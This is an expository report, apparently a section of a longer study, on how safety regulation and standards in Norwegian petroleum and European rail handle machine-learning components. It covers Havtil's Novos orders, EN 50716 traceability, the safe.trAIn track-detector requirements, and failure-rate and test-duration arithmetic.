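Engineers have no agreed way to calculate the probability that software contains a serious weakness, or that the inputs exposing it will occur in service, so they use fixed assumptions instead. Markussen and colleagues explain that, under the standards Havtil refers to, engineers must assume that a control function without a SIL will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. If the barrier behind that function depends on a person acting, the standards recommend crediting the barrier with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

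Under these assumptions, a company that relies on an operator to stop a learned crane controller cannot claim a rate below one unprotected dangerous fault per 100 years, however well the controller did in tests. The same limit applies to a conventional controller. The company still has to estimate whether the learned one is worse, and Markussen and colleagues expect AI to make that estimate harder.

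The company also decides whether one such fault in 100 years is acceptable, because Havtil requires companies to have risk acceptance criteria but doesn't set the limits. Shared standards keep companies at a similar level of safety for conventional equipment, but with AI, two operators could assess the same crane controller, reach opposite decisions and both believe they had followed the regulations.

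A company can show compliance more easily when an automatic safety function with its own sensors protects the process. If those sensors measure everything needed to tell whether the process is within safe limits, the company can argue that the shutdown will work whatever the learned controller does. This argument would suit a controller like the one at ENEOS better than one that drills a well, because a driller often has to consider many readings together to judge whether something is wrong.

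Equinor's safety specialists are more optimistic about existing methods. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) argue that AI fits into the barrier management that oil companies already practise. They ask what role the AI has on a particular installation. It may act as a barrier by shutting down equipment, monitor the condition of other barriers, or help an operator diagnose a plant when alarms flood the control room. Knowing the role is more informative than a laboratory accuracy score, because the same prediction error can be harmless in one role and fatal in another. They acknowledge that applying this approach will need practical tools that don't yet exist. They also want qualification to continue throughout the system's life, since some AI models change in service.

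Havtil has found that many companies don't reach the stage where these difficulties arise. Lootz and colleagues report that some developers and managers didn't know that new technology must be qualified before use. Suppliers did not always tell buyers when they changed a product, or which data and model versions it used. Buyers who lack this information can't meet the documentation rule, because they don't know what to document. Lootz adds in Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* that many developers from other industries know little about barriers or major accidents.

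These findings come from audits and meetings since 2018. Lootz and colleagues judge that most AI projects handle safety risks inadequately, but they don't give the number of projects. They also met developers who understood major accidents and were keen to qualify their systems, so some of the failures come from missing skills and could be fixed with training. Even a company with excellent staff would still lack standards and a way to calculate software failure. Premise 2 is therefore true for some uses of AI and unproven for others.

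### Whether supervisors can check it

The best test of premise 3 is Novos, a system that automates drilling operations. Havtil's orders don't describe Novos as AI, and it may contain no learned component. But in *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, a presentation on AI and maintenance, Lootz (2026) lists automated drilling among the industry's uses of AI, and section 9 applies to new technology whether or not it has a learned component. If Havtil has trouble enforcing section 9 for Novos, enforcing it for a trained network is unlikely to be easier.

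After an audit in 2022, Havtil (2022) ordered Equinor to qualify Novos by 1 May 2023 and to take compensatory measures in the meantime. Five installations were using the system at the time. Havtil and Equinor met three times in 2023, and Havtil repeatedly asked Equinor to clarify its criteria. Havtil then learned through other supervision that more rigs were using Novos. In September 2025 Equinor confirmed this and said that it still rated the system "ready for first use" and that the qualification had not changed since the 2022 order. Havtil (2025) called the expansion a serious breach and issued a new order on 19 December. The order gave Equinor until 1 June 2026 to comply and required it to complete the qualification before using Novos on any further installation. Rigs already using Novos were not required to stop using it.

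Havtil (2026) gave another operator, Vår Energi, a similar order on 5 February. The auditors found that the company had no process for qualifying technology. According to the audit report, Vår Energi regarded Novos and a second drilling system as proven because the industry had used them since 2017, and relied on the suppliers' assessments. For other systems, it used its general procedure for managing changes. It cited the recommended practice DNV-RP-A203 but could not show the auditors any criteria of the kind described in that document.

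Vår Energi concluded that Novos needed no qualification because it had been in use elsewhere for several years. That reasoning looks weak, since Equinor, one of the companies using Novos, had not finished qualifying it. Each new user adds to a product's apparent track record, even if nobody has tested the product against the regulations. The same could easily happen with a learned component, particularly if suppliers retrain it between customers.

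Later audits found related problems. In May 2026, Havtil (2026) audited Aker BP's Yggdrasil development, where onshore staff will control several offshore installations, and found non-conformities in how automated sequences were qualified and how employees took part in digital projects. In another audit ending in July, Havtil (2026) found that an Equinor project had not kept its process safety and process control systems independent of each other.

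Supervisors can check whether criteria exist, whether a company has completed its qualification and whether two systems are separate. The Equinor and Vår Energi cases didn't require a harder judgement, because the necessary evidence was missing. If a company presents a full set of test results for a learned kick detector, Havtil will have to decide whether the tests include enough rare kicks. It will have no petroleum standard for AI to compare them with unless the industry writes one first.

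Supervisors also lack accident data. Norway's petroleum industry has improved its safety partly by reporting and investigating near misses, but Lootz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were no criteria for reporting AI incidents. Nobody had reported one to Havtil, and they knew of no investigation of an AI incident in the petroleum industry anywhere. The absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, since a company might record a missed kick as an operator error or a sensor fault without mentioning the software.

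Havtil had 187 employees at the end of 2025 and published 142 audit reports that year, on subjects ranging from cranes to chemical exposure. It issued 27 orders, up from 10 in 2024. In its annual report, Havtil says the industry is maturing in its use of AI. Lootz's February 2026 presentation is less encouraging, and the Havtil observations it lists include AI systems that companies do not qualify. Both accounts could be accurate if companies now discuss the risks more seriously but haven't yet changed what they do before installation.

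Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Like the Norwegian regulations, it leaves the choice of technology open, so it covers learned components too. The point of control differs, because operators of offshore installations in Britain need an accepted safety case before they start work and again before a material change. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act, also helps to regulate these installations. If an operator treated automated drilling as a material change, the regulator would see the safety argument before the system went into use. However, the operator first decides whether a change is material, so a British regulator could also find out late.

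### How section 11 may restrict AI more than a technique table

Since 2015 the Norwegian petroleum regulations have defined risk as the consequences of an activity, with associated uncertainty. Lootz and colleagues explain that Havtil wanted to correct a habit of looking only at probabilities and consequences. A failure probability of one in 10,000 is better supported when it comes from decades of records on thousands of valves than from a few months with a new model. The 2015 definition requires companies to take that difference into account.

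Section 11 requires an operator with insufficient knowledge of how a solution would behave to choose one that reduces the uncertainty. Suppose a platform operator must choose between a conventional controller with 20 years of records and a learned controller that did slightly better in a six-month trial. The learned controller looks safer on the trial results alone, but six months may include no serious upset, so the operator knows little about how it would behave in one. If that knowledge is insufficient, the operator could keep the conventional controller, or let the learned one only give advice until it has been through more upsets.

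A technique table wouldn't affect this choice, because both controllers are outside the safety function. Section 11 covers every technical, operational or organisational solution that affects health, safety or the environment, including condition monitoring. It may also be harder to satisfy than a technique table, where a developer can justify a technique marked NR (not recommended) with written reasons that an assessor accepts. Under section 11, a company that argues persuasively that its AI will probably work must still reduce its uncertainty. The paragraph that sets this duty has no exception for disproportionate cost, although the paragraph before it does.

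AI can reduce uncertainty as well as add to it. According to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026), Equinor uses AI to monitor more than 700 rotating machines through 24,000 sensors. Staff could hardly follow that many signals by hand, so the system may tell them things they would otherwise not know, but they have to trust a model that may miss a rare fault. Section 11 gives no method for weighing the added knowledge against that risk. A company could reasonably use the warnings but keep the old inspection and test intervals until it knows how many faults the model misses. Markussen and colleagues likewise see a risk in using such monitoring to justify longer test intervals.

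The restriction has seen little use so far. Where its letter addresses section 11, Havtil discusses reducing known AI risks but gives no example of applying the paragraph on uncertainty. Elsewhere in the letter, it invokes the precautionary principle because knowledge about AI is weak. The orders to Equinor and Vår Energi enforce section 9. A company also first decides for itself whether it knows enough, so a confident company may never apply the paragraph. Lootz and colleagues quote the chief executive of a major operator as saying that the biggest risk with AI is not using it.

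Section 11 has one clear advantage over line 13 of the rail standard, which stays the same until a committee changes it. Section 11 restricts a learned component less as a company gathers evidence and becomes less uncertain about it. A formula with three learned coefficients that engineers can check by hand might face almost no restriction from the start.

### Verdict: kept with new evidence

Requiring a level of performance and allowing any suitable means of achieving it is still sound for learned components. Havtil found companies installing systems without the proof that section 9 already requires, so its findings give no reason to rewrite the requirement. More detailed wording on AI would probably not have made Equinor finish its qualification sooner.

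The usual proof has to change, because a supplier's assurance and a few years of use on other rigs are too weak as evidence for a learned component, and DNV-RP-A203 needs a supplement for software and training data. Markussen and colleagues recommend that the industry write joint guidelines for AI. These should state which failures and accidents the tests must include, how to judge whether the data represent them, and what a supplier must disclose about each version of a model. They should also set a common limit for acceptable risk, so that the decision on a crane controller doesn't depend on which company owns the crane. Havtil would need criteria for reporting AI incidents so that it can find out whether systems that pass these tests are safe in service.

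## Complete specification traced to code and tests

Havtil lets a company decide how to prove that its software works. EN 50716 gives engineers who write software for European railways less choice. It requires them to specify everything the system must do, break the specification down into requirements on software components, trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and show that their tests cover both the requirements and the code. CENELEC considers the checks in this process a major part of what makes railway software dependable.

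### An interlocking rule and a person on the track

Under a simplified interlocking rule, a signal may show green only if the points ahead are locked, the track beyond them is clear and no conflicting route is set. A programmer writes this as one condition with three terms. A reviewer can find the line, compare it with the requirement and see whether a term is missing. The three terms allow eight combinations of inputs, only one of which should give a green signal, and a tester can run all eight.

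A rule with 20 terms has over a million combinations of true and false values, so testers use coverage measures to choose among them. One of these, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each term can change the result by itself. If the rule requires all 20 terms to be true, 21 tests are enough: one with every term true, and one for each term with only that term false.

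The early steps still work for the requirement "detect a person on the track". Engineers can use the train's speed and braking performance to calculate how far ahead it must detect someone. They can then divide the job among a learned component that marks the track in a camera image, another that marks people, and a conventional program that brakes if someone is on the track. The braking program is as easy to trace as the interlocking rule.

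A requirement of this kind can expose a bad detector even if it doesn't define the object to be detected. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), from the University of York, starts from a British rule that drivers should be able to see a signal four to eight seconds before passing it. At 125 mph, that is 220 to 440 metres. The researchers tested a detector based on a public railway dataset, and it failed to find the signal at 400 metres.

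Engineers can't trace a complete specification to code and tests for a component that detects people, because they can't specify that component completely. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) illustrates this with pedestrians. A standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this description leaves out someone in a wheelchair. An object over eight feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but most shorter objects aren't either. The words "leg" and "torso" are also as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is.

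Developers therefore train the component on labelled images, and nobody writes the missing definition. The links to code and tests then fail too. No reviewer can point to the parameters that make the network recognise a person in a wheelchair, so the requirement can't be traced to any particular piece of code. Tests could cover all eight possible inputs to the interlocking rule, but they can't cover every possible one-megapixel greyscale image, because the number of such images has more than two million digits.

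Code coverage is also much less meaningful for a neural network. A single image runs nearly every line of the program that executes the network, so a tester could report almost complete statement coverage after one test. Researchers have proposed replacements such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate. But the tests could activate every unit and still miss relevant cases, such as a person in a wheelchair.

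### What stays conventional

CENELEC describes machine learning as three steps: building a set of training data, building a model whose parameters are still undetermined, and designing an algorithm that adjusts them. The last two steps are ordinary software engineering, as is writing the platform software that runs the trained network on the train. If a fault in that software cut off the left edge of every image, a test with a known image would reveal it, and an engineer could trace it to a line of code.

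The classes in TR 5469 separate a network from the libraries that run it in much the same way. Engineers could evaluate the trained network statistically, but Ladkin notes that this is still controversial for safety software.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) analyse the steering system of an autonomous train from the German project KI-LOK. They use the B method, a mathematical technique for proving that a design has stated properties. They don't attempt such a proof for the learned perception system, and instead add a program that checks its results while the train is running.

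Similarly, engineers building a ship's collision avoidance system can write and test the rule that a power-driven vessel gives way to another crossing from its starboard side, but they can't completely describe what the other vessel looks like at dusk in rain.

### The four challenges in Annex C.3

The four unsolved challenges in CENELEC's draft guidance all concern the learned part.

The training data have to include enough cases that the train is sufficiently unlikely to meet a situation missing from them, but the guidance doesn't define "sufficiently". The labels also have to be accurate. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first. People on a railway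 are probably easier to label than web pages, but a half-hidden person 300 metres away may not be.

Verification means checking the result of each development step against the step before. Engineers who can't tell how much of a conventional program their tests cover can use static analysis instead, which examines code without running it. CENELEC points out that static analysis doesn't work for trained software, because the software's structure can't be analysed.

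Validation checks whether the finished function is the one people wanted. A network is useful because it can handle images that nobody described in advance, but those images have no written answer to check it against. A network meant to detect people may do well on every test and still have learned to detect something else.

The last challenge combines adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input to produce a wrong output, with missing causality. A network learns whatever correlates with the labels. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, average brightness might correlate with pedestrians in one dataset but has nothing to do with what makes someone a pedestrian.

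Zeller (2025) reports a possible railway case in *safe.trAIn*, a talk on the German research project of the same name. Researchers tested whether a network had learned the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail". It had, but the two scores were identical, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network was responding to context shared by both concepts. If that context is the track, the network might do worse when snow covers the rails.

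### The audit of ISO 26262

In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki went through the software part of ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, requirement by requirement to see how much of it would still apply given these problems. It has 83 software methods. They judged which verification and testing methods remain usable if there is no specification, or if people can't interpret the software. They gave double weight to methods the standard highly recommends and averaged the results over its four integrity levels.

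| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians has neither a full specification nor a readable structure. Salay and Czarnecki didn't score that combination, but presumably at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods still apply to such a network. These figures count methods and don't measure how much more dangerous the software becomes.

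The audit lists 14 existing requirements that machine learning affects and adds 12 new ones. Most of the 14 remain in some form. The main amendment replaces the complete specification with the strongest partial specification that engineers can write, plus requirements on the data. A partial specification might state that a pedestrian must still be classified as a pedestrian when the figure moves sideways in the image or when snow falls. Unlike a test set, such a statement covers an unlimited number of images.

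One new requirement is a decision gate that allows machine learning only if a conventional program can't do the job acceptably. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" passes the gate, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" doesn't, because ordinary signal processing can find obstacles in lidar and radar data.

This gate would be useful on a railway, where a train should brake for both a person and a fallen tree. The safe.trAIn design includes a conventional object detector alongside the learned ones. By itself, a conventional detector might also stop the train for a drifting plastic bag, so it probably can't replace the learned ones.

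According to the audit, ISO 26262 treats every failed test as serious, and a programmer can correct a conventional program for every input known to cause an error. But a trained network normally fails some of its tests, and retraining it to fix one failure may cause another. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers analyse why each test passed or failed, since a network can also pass for the wrong reason.

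Carmakers have had a specification for AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024, but rail engineers have no equivalent. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, explain that ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to develop AI and build a safety argument, but doesn't set the safety requirements that the AI must meet.

### Requirements on data and models, and an argument to join them

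Shahbeigi and Hawkins found plenty of research on what to require of data. In one scheme, the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a train's person detector, engineers might require images taken from cab height, images of people in wheelchairs, enough images taken at night, and labels that fit each figure closely. They could then set measurable requirements for the model, such as the share of people it must detect at 200 metres in rain.

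The survey found few concrete solutions for traceability. One proposal replaces the lowest level of requirements with the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings. Another links six kinds of engineering model in a matrix but doesn't explain why the links hold. AMLAS, a guide to assuring machine learning, requires the model to have safety requirements but doesn't explain in detail how to write them.

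Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend satisfaction arguments, written reasons why meeting the lower requirements will satisfy the one above. For the interlocking rule, the argument is simply that the code contains the same three terms as the requirement. For a person detector, engineers would have to explain why, say, 5,000 pictures of people in rain are enough to support a claim about all rain on that line.

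### The safe.trAIn method on the track detector

The safe.trAIn project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, is the most detailed attempt to build such a chain for a train. According to DIN, the German standards body, the partners designed a concept for a fully automated regional train and validated it in a virtual test field. Their method starts from a list of 22 AI safety concerns, such as inaccurate labels or poor performance in bad weather. Engineers break each relevant concern down into goals, and each goal into requirements that can be verified with a yes or no.

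*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the method on the track detector, which classifies each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. If it puts the track in the wrong place, the train may not respond to a person standing on the line.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures the detector's performance. It is the number of pixels that both the detector and the correct label mark as track, divided by the number that either marks as track. A perfect result is 1. The mean IoU over a set of images is the mIoU.

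In the table below, *x*, *ε* and *v* are limits that the team must set before testing.

| Concern | Verifiable requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | Labelling follows quality guidelines, and labellers pass a test on them | Yes or no |
| Inaccurate labels | People review a share of the labels | More than *x*% |
| Inaccurate labels | Training on deliberately inaccurate labels changes the mIoU only slightly | Difference of at most *ε*₁ |
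| Inaccurate labels | Staff correct or remove images whose estimated label accuracy is too low | Any score below *v*₁ |
| Synthetic data | The mIoU is similar on real and synthetic images | Difference of at most *ε*₂ |
| Synthetic data | Real and synthetic images activate the network in similar ways | Distance of at most *ε*₃ |
| Lack of robustness | Experts approve the reasons for leaving out deliberate attacks | Yes or no |
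| Lack of robustness | The mIoU is high enough in each listed condition, such as dust on the lens | At least *v*₂, set separately for each condition |
| Lack of robustness | The mIoU is high enough on images designed to reveal unknown weaknesses | At least *v*₃ |

The labelling requirements address ordinary mistakes. For example, if one person marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track, the network learns from two different definitions. A written guideline can prevent this, and an assessor can check that the guideline exists.

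Schnitzer and colleagues leave the numerical limits to a team of safety, AI and railway specialists. This is reasonable for a general method, because the right number depends on the train and the line. But the limits decide whether the detector passes, so two teams could use the same table and reach opposite conclusions.

The choice of metric matters too. Suppose the track fills 10,000 pixels of an image, and the part beyond 300 metres fills only 300 of them. A detector that misses all of this distant track but classifies every other pixel correctly has an IoU of 0.97, although a fast train may need more than 300 metres to stop. A separate limit for distant track would reveal this failure.

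The team left out deliberate attacks because its risk analysis rated their likelihood as negligible. That may be true of a regional train today, but the rating is a judgement about people's intentions, and testing the detector can't confirm it.

### What the project could and could not show

Zeller and Schnitzer reviewed all 22 concerns at the end of the project. For 17, they identified methods that can show developers have dealt with the concern, such as training curves and document reviews. They considered concept drift, a change over time in what the detector is supposed to recognise, irrelevant because people will not evolve during the life of a regional train.

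The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with the other four:

- Synthetic data: the partners had a theoretical argument about the gap between synthetic and real images, but neither they nor any publication they knew of had shown that the gap was harmless.
- Corner cases: they lacked methods for finding the rare, difficult situations, and a reliable way to detect inputs outside the operating domain.
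- Uncertainty: the project didn't address how to limit the model's uncertainty and monitor it in service.
- Data drift: methods exist, but nobody had applied them to this train.

More work may be enough to solve the data drift problem, but synthetic data and corner cases are harder problems, and each makes the other worse. Photographs of people in front of moving trains are rare, so developers create synthetic ones. Tests of the most dangerous situations then depend on images that may not represent the real world well enough.

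The project's work on the safety argument was more successful. Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, led this work using Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects safety claims to their evidence. The partners produced example safety cases for the track detector and for a component that combines several detectors' results.

*safe.trAIn*, the final report by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues on Fraunhofer's share of the project, found no established procedure for judging whether a set of metrics provides enough evidence. They considered checking the metrics against existing standards, but the standards were too abstract.

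Fraunhofer also developed a metric for weaknesses that may not show up in a detector's average performance. A program labels each person in the test images by characteristics such as age and clothing, then searches for the combinations on which the detector performs worst. On a public railway dataset, it identified the five groups with the worst results. The automatic labels were fairly good for age and gender but unreliable for posture, which is a serious limitation if the person has fallen onto the track.

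The next German project, AutomatedTrain, has an easier specification. Digitale Schiene Deutschland limits the project's driverless trips to trains without passengers, travelling at no more than 40 km/h. At that speed a train covers about 11 metres a second, so its sensors don't need to detect things nearly as far ahead.

### Whether model metrics are evidence of safety

In his talk, Zeller compared safety requirements with machine-learning metrics and asked, "Is this really 'evidence'?" The safety requirement is about people, but an mIoU of 0.9 describes how well two sets of pixels overlap. Shahbeigi and Hawkins make a similar point about recall, the share of real cases a detector finds. High recall doesn't necessarily mean safe operation, because the danger depends on which cases the detector misses and where. Schnitzer and colleagues accept that addressing every concern on their list would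 not give an estimate of the probability of harm.

The usual evidence for conventional software doesn't estimate how often it will fail either. Full branch coverage of an interlocking's code, for example, doesn't give its failure rate. ISO 26262, as Salay and Czarnecki explain, relies on rigorous development, much as a SIL does for systematic failures. Metrics for a learned component could also count as signs of rigour. Zeller adds that metrics are only part of the safety case, which also depends on redundant detectors, an understanding of why the system reaches its results, and monitoring in service.

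This defence is only partly convincing. Branch coverage is useful evidence because the tests come from a specification and a reviewer can read the code. The mIoU lacks both kinds of support, so its usefulness as evidence depends on the argument that connects it to a hazard. For the track detector, engineers would have to show how much of the distant track the detector can miss before the train can no longer stop in time, and set the limit from that. The project set an overall target of missing no more than 1% of obstacles, but converting this into a hazard rate requires further assumptions.

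### Verdict: rewritten

CENELEC expects the usual techniques to stay in use, with additions for the training process and the trained software. This approach is right for the training program, the platform software and the braking rule, which can all meet the requirement as written. The learned component can't meet it, even with more evidence, because nobody can write a complete specification of a person.

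Under the rewritten requirement, engineers would completely specify whatever they can and trace it to code and tests as they do now. They could use a learned component only for the rest. For that part, they would write the strongest partial specification they can, set requirements on the data and the model before testing begins, and explain in writing how each requirement reduces a named hazard.

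Condition monitoring could meet this requirement fairly easily, since staff can compare a prediction about valve XV-101 with its measured closing time. A learned process controller could meet it too, if engineers put the limits on its commands in conventional code. The obstacle detector would still fail, because developers can't yet show that synthetic images are good enough or that they have found the corner cases. But an assessor who rejected it could at least tell the supplier which evidence was missing, whereas an NR in a technique table doesn't identify what is missing.

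## Integrity levels and failure-rate targets

Once engineers have specified a person detector as fully as they can, an assessor will ask how often it will miss someone. Safety standards express this requirement as "dangerous failures shall be rarer than X per hour", where X comes from the safety integrity level (SIL) or tolerable hazard rate (THR). Before the system enters service, somebody therefore has to estimate how often it will fail, and the standards explain how to do this mainly for hardware.

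### Rates for hardware, process for software

*Missing the Mark*, a consultancy paper on Australian rail safety by Gabler and Hiremath, shows how engineers divide a target among hardware units. In its example, the hazard is a signalling system failing to detect a train, and the tolerable hazard rate (THR) is 5×10⁻⁸ per hour. The system has 70 units, 60 of which are axle counters (devices that count wheels in and out of a section of track). If the units share the target equally, each may fail dangerously about 7×10⁻¹⁰ times an hour. Engineers then look up failure rates for resistors, transistors and other parts in industry databases and check that each unit stays within its share.

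Software normally gets no share of the failure-rate target. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the same practice in aviation, where the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. Developers are expected to work more rigorously when the consequences of failure are worse, and if they do, engineers leave software faults out of the calculation. The reasoning is that a conventional program fails only where it contains a mistake, which people can find and correct if they look hard enough.

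Applying reliability targets to software was already a compromise before machine learning. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that IEC 61508 sets a reliability target for a safety function but doesn't require developers to show that its software is reliable enough to meet that target. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had shown this adequately to an assessor, and thought doing so should be routine.

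A trained network makes the compromise harder to defend. If a detector misses 4% of people in tests, engineers can't count its errors as zero, and rigorous development won't remove them all. But the errors aren't random hardware failures either. As Pai explains, a frozen model always gives the same answer to the same image. Gabler and Hiremath's description of AI as non-deterministic therefore doesn't fit a frozen detector, whose results vary only because the images vary. Its probability of failure is

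P(failure) = Σ P(x) · e(x)

where P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right.

The failure rate of a learned component depends on both the model and where it is used, whereas a transmitter's failure rate depends much less on the plant where it is installed. For example, if a detector misses everyone who is lying down and nobody else, and one in 200 people on the track is lying down, the probability of missing a person is 0.005. On a line where twice as many people in 200 are lying down, the probability for the same detector is 0.01.

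Ladkin and Littlewood describe conventional software in essentially the same way. Mathematically, a trained network is ordinary software with many faults that nobody can correct one by one.

### Giving the model part of the failure budget

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes that engineers treat a machine-learning model's errors like hardware failures and reserve part of the random-failure budget for them. Braband works for the train maker Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the assessment company TÜV Rheinland.

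Their example is a SIL 1 function with a PFD limit of 0.1. They allow 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for a model that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement. Calling a left object "right" is dangerous. The measurements of left objects follow a bell curve, so the engineer can choose a cut-off that only 2.5% of them exceed. The curve's mean and spread are estimated from a sample, and either could be worse than estimated. The engineer uses a pessimistic value for each and accepts a 1.25% chance that the true value is worse still. The model's total is 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125 = 0.05.

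If the engineer knew the curve exactly, the cut-off would be 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. When the engineer estimates the curve from a sample of 100 objects, the cut-off has to be about 2.6, so the system rejects more right objects.

The proposal depends on several premises, the first being that a trained network is a statistical model. This is largely correct, since training fits a function to data much as a statistician fits a line to points. Braband and Schäbe add that the model must be of a suitable type, the data must represent real use, and engineers need ways to detect outliers and measure the fit. Engineers can see most of this on a graph when they fit a line to 20 points, but not when the data are images of a million pixels.

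They also need to be able to calculate the error probability. They can do so in their example because they assume a bell curve, which is why they call the example academic. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of images of people on railway lines. A theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, but not that a particular training run has found a good approximation. Engineers can still estimate the error probability by testing the network on new images, provided the images are representative.

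The premise that this probability may count as a random failure is more disputed. The usual objection is that a model's errors cluster. As Braband and Schäbe themselves explain, this happens because a model that misclassifies one training point may also misclassify a whole set of nearby points. A detector that misses a person in fog will probably miss the same person in the next image.

Clustering of misses doesn't change the long-run average. If a detector misses 1% of people over a year, the expected number of misses is the same whether they are spread evenly or all happen on a few foggy mornings. The budget entry is therefore defensible for a single detector on a line where conditions stay the same, but it becomes wrong when the train moves to a foggier line. Engineers can also go wrong by counting a hundred images of one person as a hundred separate tests, or by multiplying the miss rates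 of several detectors as if they failed independently.

Braband and Schäbe leave the general problem open. They challenge researchers to build a safety argument for a model that sorts points on a plane into two classes when nobody knows what process generated the points. They conclude that if no such argument is possible, at least some kinds of AI can't be used for safety. Until someone builds such an argument, they see two ways to avoid an extensive assessment: using AI where errors have no critical consequences, or having a simple conventional system check every dangerous decision.

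### How long a failure-free test must last

Engineers could instead run the system and count failures. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below a target, the test must be long enough that a system failing exactly at the target rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

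e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. These factors match the tables in Ladkin and Littlewood.

| Target, dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95%) | Years for one system running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁵ | 34 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3×10⁶ | 340 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3×10⁷ | 3,400 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3×10⁸ | 34,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3×10⁹ | 340,000 |

Braband and Schäbe give 3×10⁶ hours for SIL 1 and 3×10⁸ hours for SIL 4. The SIL 1 figure corresponds to a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of its band, while the SIL 4 figure corresponds to 10⁻⁸ per hour, the lenient end. With the lenient end for both, SIL 1 needs only 3×10⁵ hours.

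Testing takes less time with a large fleet. A thousand trains running 20 hours a day accumulate 7.3 million hours a year, which would support a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour after five months and 10⁻⁷ after about four years. A rate of 10⁻⁸ would take 41 years, longer than many trains last. All the trains would have to run the same frozen model throughout. If the test plan allows for one dangerous failure, the required operating time rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ.

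The same arithmetic applies to a learned process controller. If one runs for a year without driving the pressure to the shutdown limit, this shows with 95% confidence only that it does so less than three times a year. At three demands a year, the reactor shutdown's PFD of 0.005 would mean one unprotected event in about 67 years. The standards let engineers assume a rate no lower than once in ten years for an ordinary control function, and confirming a rate below that would take 30 years without a demand.

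Functions that act on demand are easier to test, because engineers can create the demands. A PFD below 0.01 needs about 300 demands without a failure, and a PFD below 0.1 needs only 30. A team testing a learned gas detector could stage 30 small releases in a few days. The releases would have to match the leaks expected in service, since a detector that catches all 30 on a calm, sunny afternoon could still miss leaks in wind and rain.

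### Service records as evidence

A company may claim that a component is "proven in use" because it has already worked elsewhere for long enough, instead of running a special test. Ladkin and Littlewood consider the IEC 61508 annex on such claims sparse and sometimes misleading. They describe a typical case in which a client has records of about 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. That is more than enough hours, but the argument usually fails because the client can't show that the formula applies.

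One condition is that the inputs in the new use have the same distribution as those in the records. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on "identical", not "similar", and give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode in which it stops performing its critical function. If the particular combination of inputs that activates this mode never occurred in the old application but occurs occasionally in the new one, the records won't show this failure. Ladkin and Littlewood also mention software whose developers were sure it didn't depend on satellite navigation. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

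The records must also include every failure, because each unrecorded one makes the system look safer than it is. This is difficult when an obstacle detector runs passively on a train with a driver, as on the Stuttgart commuter train. If the detector misses a person, someone can record the miss if the driver sees the person, but nobody will know about it if the driver doesn't and the person steps away in time.

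A frozen network does meet one of the formula's conditions more easily than an operating system, which is that earlier inputs don't affect how the software handles the next one. An operating system carries data over from hour to hour, but Pai notes that a network without feedback loops responds only to its current input. If the detector also tracks objects from image to image, engineers can treat each approach to an obstacle as one input, as long as the tracker keeps no data from earlier approaches.

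Condition monitoring is the best candidate for a proven-in-use claim. Staff test valve XV-101 periodically, regardless of what the monitor predicts, so the test reveals a slow valve that the monitor missed. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one slow valve in ten, a company needs records of 30 slow valves, all of which the monitor caught. A company with several plants could collect these records in a reasonable time, although valves of another make would need separate records.

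Vår Energi's claim that the Novos drilling system was proven would need records of this kind.

### Six channels on a freight train

Several detectors together might reach the target even if no single one can. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) examine this possibility in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* for a driverless freight train travelling at up to 120 km/h. They set a target of 10⁻⁷ undetected obstacles per hour, the least strict rate allowed under SIL 3, because a freight train that hits something endangers fewer people than a passenger train would.

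The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network. A voter (a program that compares the results) reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The train has three such modules and brakes if their results differ. An obstacle therefore goes undetected only if all six channels miss it.

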